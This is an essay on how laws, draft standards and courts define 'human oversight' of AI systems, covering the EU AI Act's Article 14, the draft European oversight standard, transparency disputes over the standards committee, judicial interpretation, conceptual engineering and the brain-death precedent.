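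The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address which systems fall under the AI Act's strictest duties and leave the meaning of Article 14 to later guidelines. The draft, which the Commission published for comment in May 2026, states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, though, the draft makes clear that adding a human doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A provider also can't avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. Providers can still try to use the exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision.

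The most detailed text on Article 14 will probably be a European standard, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting through a joint committee called JTC 21. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) as open for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, had already issued its own recommendations to use until the standard was ready. When AESIA (2025) revised them in December 2025, the plan was still for one standard to cover human oversight, logging and transparency, but human oversight now has its own standard.

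The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Much like Baum and Laux's categories, these concern when a person acts. Other sections cover functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and testing for automation bias. From its headings, the draft appears to combine the first kind of definition with part of the third. It also seems to fall between a checklist and an empirical test, as Langer and colleagues expected of such standards.

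The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on a separate text, which DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists as a draft that was open for comment until 16 February 2026. Following an ISO standard doesn't necessarily satisfy the AI Act, even where both use the same words. The European Commission has rejected an ISO standard on managing AI as a way of meeting the Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" means different things in the two texts.

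The official text closest to a results-based definition is a set of proposed European rules for drug manufacturing, which were still a draft on 4 November 2026. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes how a manufacturer could test an AI model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the decision. In that case, the operator's training and consistent performance "should be monitored like any other manual process". The model would also have to do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer would need to know how well people did the job before.

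Bhandari also gives an example of what such monitoring can miss. A client's software rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems, and staff approved each rating. The ratings looked reasonable one at a time, but the software had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and was underrating problems at a packaging site. The company noticed only when it compared several months of ratings by site.

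| Text | What it says about the human | Status in late 2026 | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's regulations | She must understand the output, analyse it and be able to change the decision | In force; duties on automated decisions apply from January 2027 | What the overseer can do, plus a duty to analyse |
| UK Act of 2025 | Her involvement must be "meaningful" | In force | Left open, with a power for ministers to fill it in |
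| EU data protection authorities' guidelines | She needs authority, competence and actual influence | In use, not binding | What the overseer can do and whether she affects results |
| Commission's high-risk guidelines | Her involvement doesn't change a system's class | Draft published in May 2026, not binding | None |
| European standard on human oversight | She reviews afterwards, responds to alerts or monitors continuously | Draft; comments closed in October 2026 | Mostly her place in the process, with a test for automation bias |
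| Draft rules on drug manufacturing | Her performance must be monitored | Draft in November 2026 | What the overseer can be shown to do |

None of these texts defines human involvement by whose reasons the system follows. That isn't surprising, since Calvert found tracking hard to measure.

### Value choices in a technical committee

Providers don't have to follow European standards, but once the Commission has approved one and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A software company that follows the oversight standard will therefore seldom have to argue about what "effectively" means in Article 14. This worries Manheim and Homewood, who say the Act is based on the assumption that human oversight works and leaves standards bodies to define oversight in a way that makes the assumption true.

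Some of the committee's choices concern values as well as engineering. The draft standard has sections on how quickly a person must be able to react and on limits to the remaining risk, and setting such a limit means deciding how much harm other people should accept.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and that the public should be able to find out who employs the experts and who the consultants' clients are, and to read the minutes of meetings.

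In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission defends the committee by arguing that turning law into technical specifications takes industrial expertise and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Commission officials attend the meetings without voting, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a bad standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object after publication. Anyone can comment on a draft. The EU also pays for groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment to take part. The consumer group, ANEC, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for work on all kinds of standards and has experts in every JTC 21 working group.

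This is a reasonable defence of using experts, but it's weaker on openness. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. An outsider can't check this, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also stops participants from revealing who another participant works for without that person's consent. An "independent" expert could be a consultant whose clients are large technology firms. The Commission answers that drafts and minutes are not yet law, so court rulings that opened finished standards to the public don't apply to them. That may be right, but it means people can comment on a clause without knowing who wanted it.

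The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied and asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

Publishing the experts' employers would still leave open what a committee should decide. The Commission will check the standards against criteria that include leaving no room for arbitrary choices and avoiding interpretation of the law. It is hard to see how a standard on Article 14 can meet both, because the article requires only that the overseer's abilities be "appropriate and proportionate". The committee would be interpreting those words if it set a maximum share of missed errors, but if it told each provider to set and record a share, it would leave the choice to the provider.

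Under the same list, requirements should concern the product and not a firm's competence or resources. A requirement for a stop button easily fits that rule, but giving a reviewer only thirty seconds per file is a problem of resources. DIN describes the oversight standard as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may offer a bank little guidance on staffing. It could still affect the bank indirectly, because the draft has a section on measures for deployers to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. A provider could therefore specify how many files one reviewer may handle.

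It would be better to divide the work. Legislators, or ministers who answer to them, could decide what share of wrongful refusals a reviewer may miss. The committee could then work out how many errors a tester must plant, how to hide them and what records to keep, which technical committees do well. The UK's Act makes the first step possible. In the EU, the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards fall short, though in its reply the Commission said it had no plans to. A minister might use such a power to declare a very weak review meaningful, but Parliament would have to approve that in public, and voters would know who was responsible.

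### When a judge prefers a better definition

Courts ultimately decide what most of these texts mean. A judge who thinks a results-based definition of oversight is best still has to ask whether the law allows her to adopt it.

*Legal Interpretation, Conceptual Ethics, and Alternative Legal Concepts* (Plunkett 2023) distinguishes two things a judge does. The first is legal interpretation. On an account by the philosopher Mark Greenberg, which the paper discusses, this means trying to find out what a provision contributes to existing law, and the judge can succeed or fail at it. The second is deciding the case, which may require her to consider what would be good policy. The difference shows when existing law "runs out" and doesn't settle a case she must still decide.

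Suppose a judge has to rule on whether the second bank's oversight is "effective" under Article 14, and she adopts a results-based definition. If the Act's wording and purpose already require the overseer to reduce risk, she is interpreting the law. But if the wording and purpose leave open whether a trained person with a stop button is enough, and she chooses the definition because it protects more people, on many theories she is changing the law.

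Philosophers disagree about what determines the content of the law. H. L. A. Hart held that it ultimately depends only on social facts, such as what legislators enacted and which rules officials accept. Greenberg holds that it consists of the genuine moral obligations, rights and powers that legal institutions have brought about by their actions. A judge who follows Greenberg can therefore treat the unfairness of unchecked refusals as evidence of what Article 14 has required all along, whereas one who follows Hart can do so only if the sources of law require her to take fairness into account.

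The difference matters to the bank because the EU's Court of Justice normally treats its rulings as stating what a provision has meant since it came into force. So the bank might learn in 2030 that it had been breaking the law since December 2027. That is fair if a careful lawyer could have worked out the answer, but harsher if the court chose between two equally good readings. Even then, a bank that picked the cheapest reading of a vague word knew it was taking a risk.

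Plunkett also considers a more radical kind of argument, that some judges should replace what we now call legal interpretation with a different activity under the same name. He suggests watching for the ideological role that statements about interpretation can play. "I am only interpreting the Act" can conceal a choice, much as "she is in the loop" did at the bank. A judge who finds the text leaves the point open would do better to say so and explain which purpose she relied on. Legislators who disagree about the purpose can then change the text.

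### Which terms anyone can redesign

Judges and committees may have less power over a word than they think. Van de Poel distinguishes generic from specific concepts. A specific concept has a fairly well-defined function in a particular practice, and specialists have often created it for that purpose. A generic concept has many functions in many practices. "Control" is generic. Engineers use it to mean keeping a machine's output within bounds, political philosophers use it to mean the people's power over collective decisions, and Martha Nussbaum lists control over one's environment among the basic human capabilities.

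Van de Poel gives two practical reasons why nobody can redesign a generic concept the way an engineer redesigns a part. First, the concept is closely tied to others, in this case responsibility, autonomy and democracy, so changing it would affect them too. Second, no designer controls how everyone else uses the word.

He also has two reasons why nobody should try. Such concepts have so many functions that there is no agreed standard for judging a new version better, and it is unclear who would have the authority to impose a new version. Philosophers don't have it, and van de Poel thinks that even an elected government would be technocratic and ultimately authoritarian if it tried to settle what a word like "liberty" means. Specialists who design a specific concept have a stronger claim, because the concept has a clear function within their own practice. For example, astronomers could redefine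 "planet" for astronomy.

"Human oversight" falls somewhere between specific and generic, which is a difference of degree. Van de Poel counts a concept as generic if it either lacks a well-defined function or is used in many different practices. Article 14 gives human oversight a single aim, preventing or minimising risks, which makes it fairly specific. But the article applies to hiring, loans, border control and medical devices, and people also expect oversight to make someone answerable and to ensure that applicants are treated with respect. The term is even more generic in the OECD's principles, which cover every kind of AI.

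Meaningful human control is a weaker example of a specific concept than he suggests. He observes that a specific concept can become more generic as people take it into new settings, and this one has spread from weapons to cars and healthcare. Even in the weapons talks, governments didn't agree on what it was for.

Regulators should define narrower terms. A regulator could define "oversight of credit decisions" by the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and "oversight of automated insulin pumps" by how fast a nurse can take over. Neither definition would require people to use "oversight" that way in ordinary life, just as New York's tax office can count burritos as sandwiches without changing what people call a sandwich. Van de Poel's worry about authoritarian governments therefore doesn't apply to such definitions.

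Narrow terms would require a company that sells software to banks, hospitals and employers to keep track of several definitions, and they can't cover uses that nobody has thought of. Van de Poel thinks generic concepts are indispensable because people can apply them to new situations. That is another reason to keep a general duty of human oversight alongside the narrow definitions.

### The precedent of brain death

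In medicine, a committee designed a concept and the law adopted it. From the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after all brain activity had stopped, and doctors didn't know whether to treat such patients as alive. In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII, who referred the question back to the medical profession. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed criteria for what became known as brain death.

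Van de Poel attributes its success to its narrow purpose. Doctors needed to know how to treat patients in irreversible comas and when they could remove organs for transplant, and the committee answered those questions without working out a general theory of life and death. Others think it did change the meaning of "death". The committee's report partly supports this view, since the committee announces "a new criterion for death" in the first sentence.

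The concept of brain death did take hold. An American model law of 1981 counts people as dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have. Every US state now recognises brain death in some form.

But the disputes have not ended. New Jersey doesn't allow doctors to declare someone dead based on brain function if that would violate the person's religious beliefs. In 2013 doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain-dead after surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law treated her as alive until 2018, and she has a death certificate from each state. Similarly, a bank whose reviewer does the same work in two countries could meet one country's definition of human oversight and not the other's.

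Critics also point out that the usual bedside tests don't check all functions of the entire brain. In some patients who meet the criteria, the brain still releases hormones that regulate the body's water. A commission that drafts model state laws tried to revise the definition but paused in 2023 because its members couldn't agree. If the law requires effective oversight, AI regulators could easily repeat the mistake of accepting a test that measures something less.

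Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, argues that people often overstate what the concept of brain death achieved. Ventilators had left doctors and relatives unsure what to do as well as what to say, and a definition alone couldn't settle what they should do. Halsband thinks an engineered concept gives guidance only if the people designing it work through the moral considerations behind it. She recommends reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. For oversight, this would mean asking which actual refusals a reviewer should have stopped, then choosing a definition under which the reviewer would be expected to stop them.

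The comparison with brain death is limited because doctors and firms have different incentives. Brain death spread among doctors because it was useful to those at the bedside, who risked treating the dead or killing the living without a clear line. A bank often benefits from an unclear definition of oversight, so a stricter one is unlikely to spread in the same way. Regulators would have to attach a benefit to it, most obviously a presumption that firms meeting it have complied with the law.

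### Old associations

Firms may adopt a new definition while their customers still think in terms of the old one. Fischer (2025), in *Conceptual control*, asks how well competent speakers can reason with a new sense of a familiar word. When people hear a word, they automatically fill in details typical of its usual sense, which Fischer calls stereotypical enrichment. He finds that they don't fully control this, even when they know which sense the speaker intends.

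In experiments with the psychologist Paul Engelhardt, he studied the verb "see". A person can see a problem, meaning understand it, without the problem being anywhere in particular. Readers still tended to make inferences that suit only eyesight, such as that what a person sees is in front of her, even though they knew these inferences didn't fit.

"Human oversight" could cause similar trouble. The draft European standard lists retrospective review as one of its measures. A bank that relied on that alone might have a manager look at a sample of last month's refusals, and could then tell applicants that its system is subject to human oversight. Many applicants would probably picture someone reading their file, even if the bank had sent them the definition. A judge with the definition in front of her and weeks to think is less likely to make that mistake.

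Experiments on "see" can't show how people understand a legal term, but they are a good reason to find out. Fischer suggests using such methods to work around the gap between how a term is defined and how people understand it. Before settling on a definition of "oversight", a regulator could show it to a few hundred bank customers, describe an arrangement that meets the definition, such as a monthly check of a sample of decisions, and ask whether an employee reads each application before the bank refuses it. If many wrongly say yes, it would be easier to call the arrangement a "monthly sample check" than to teach everyone a new meaning of "oversight".
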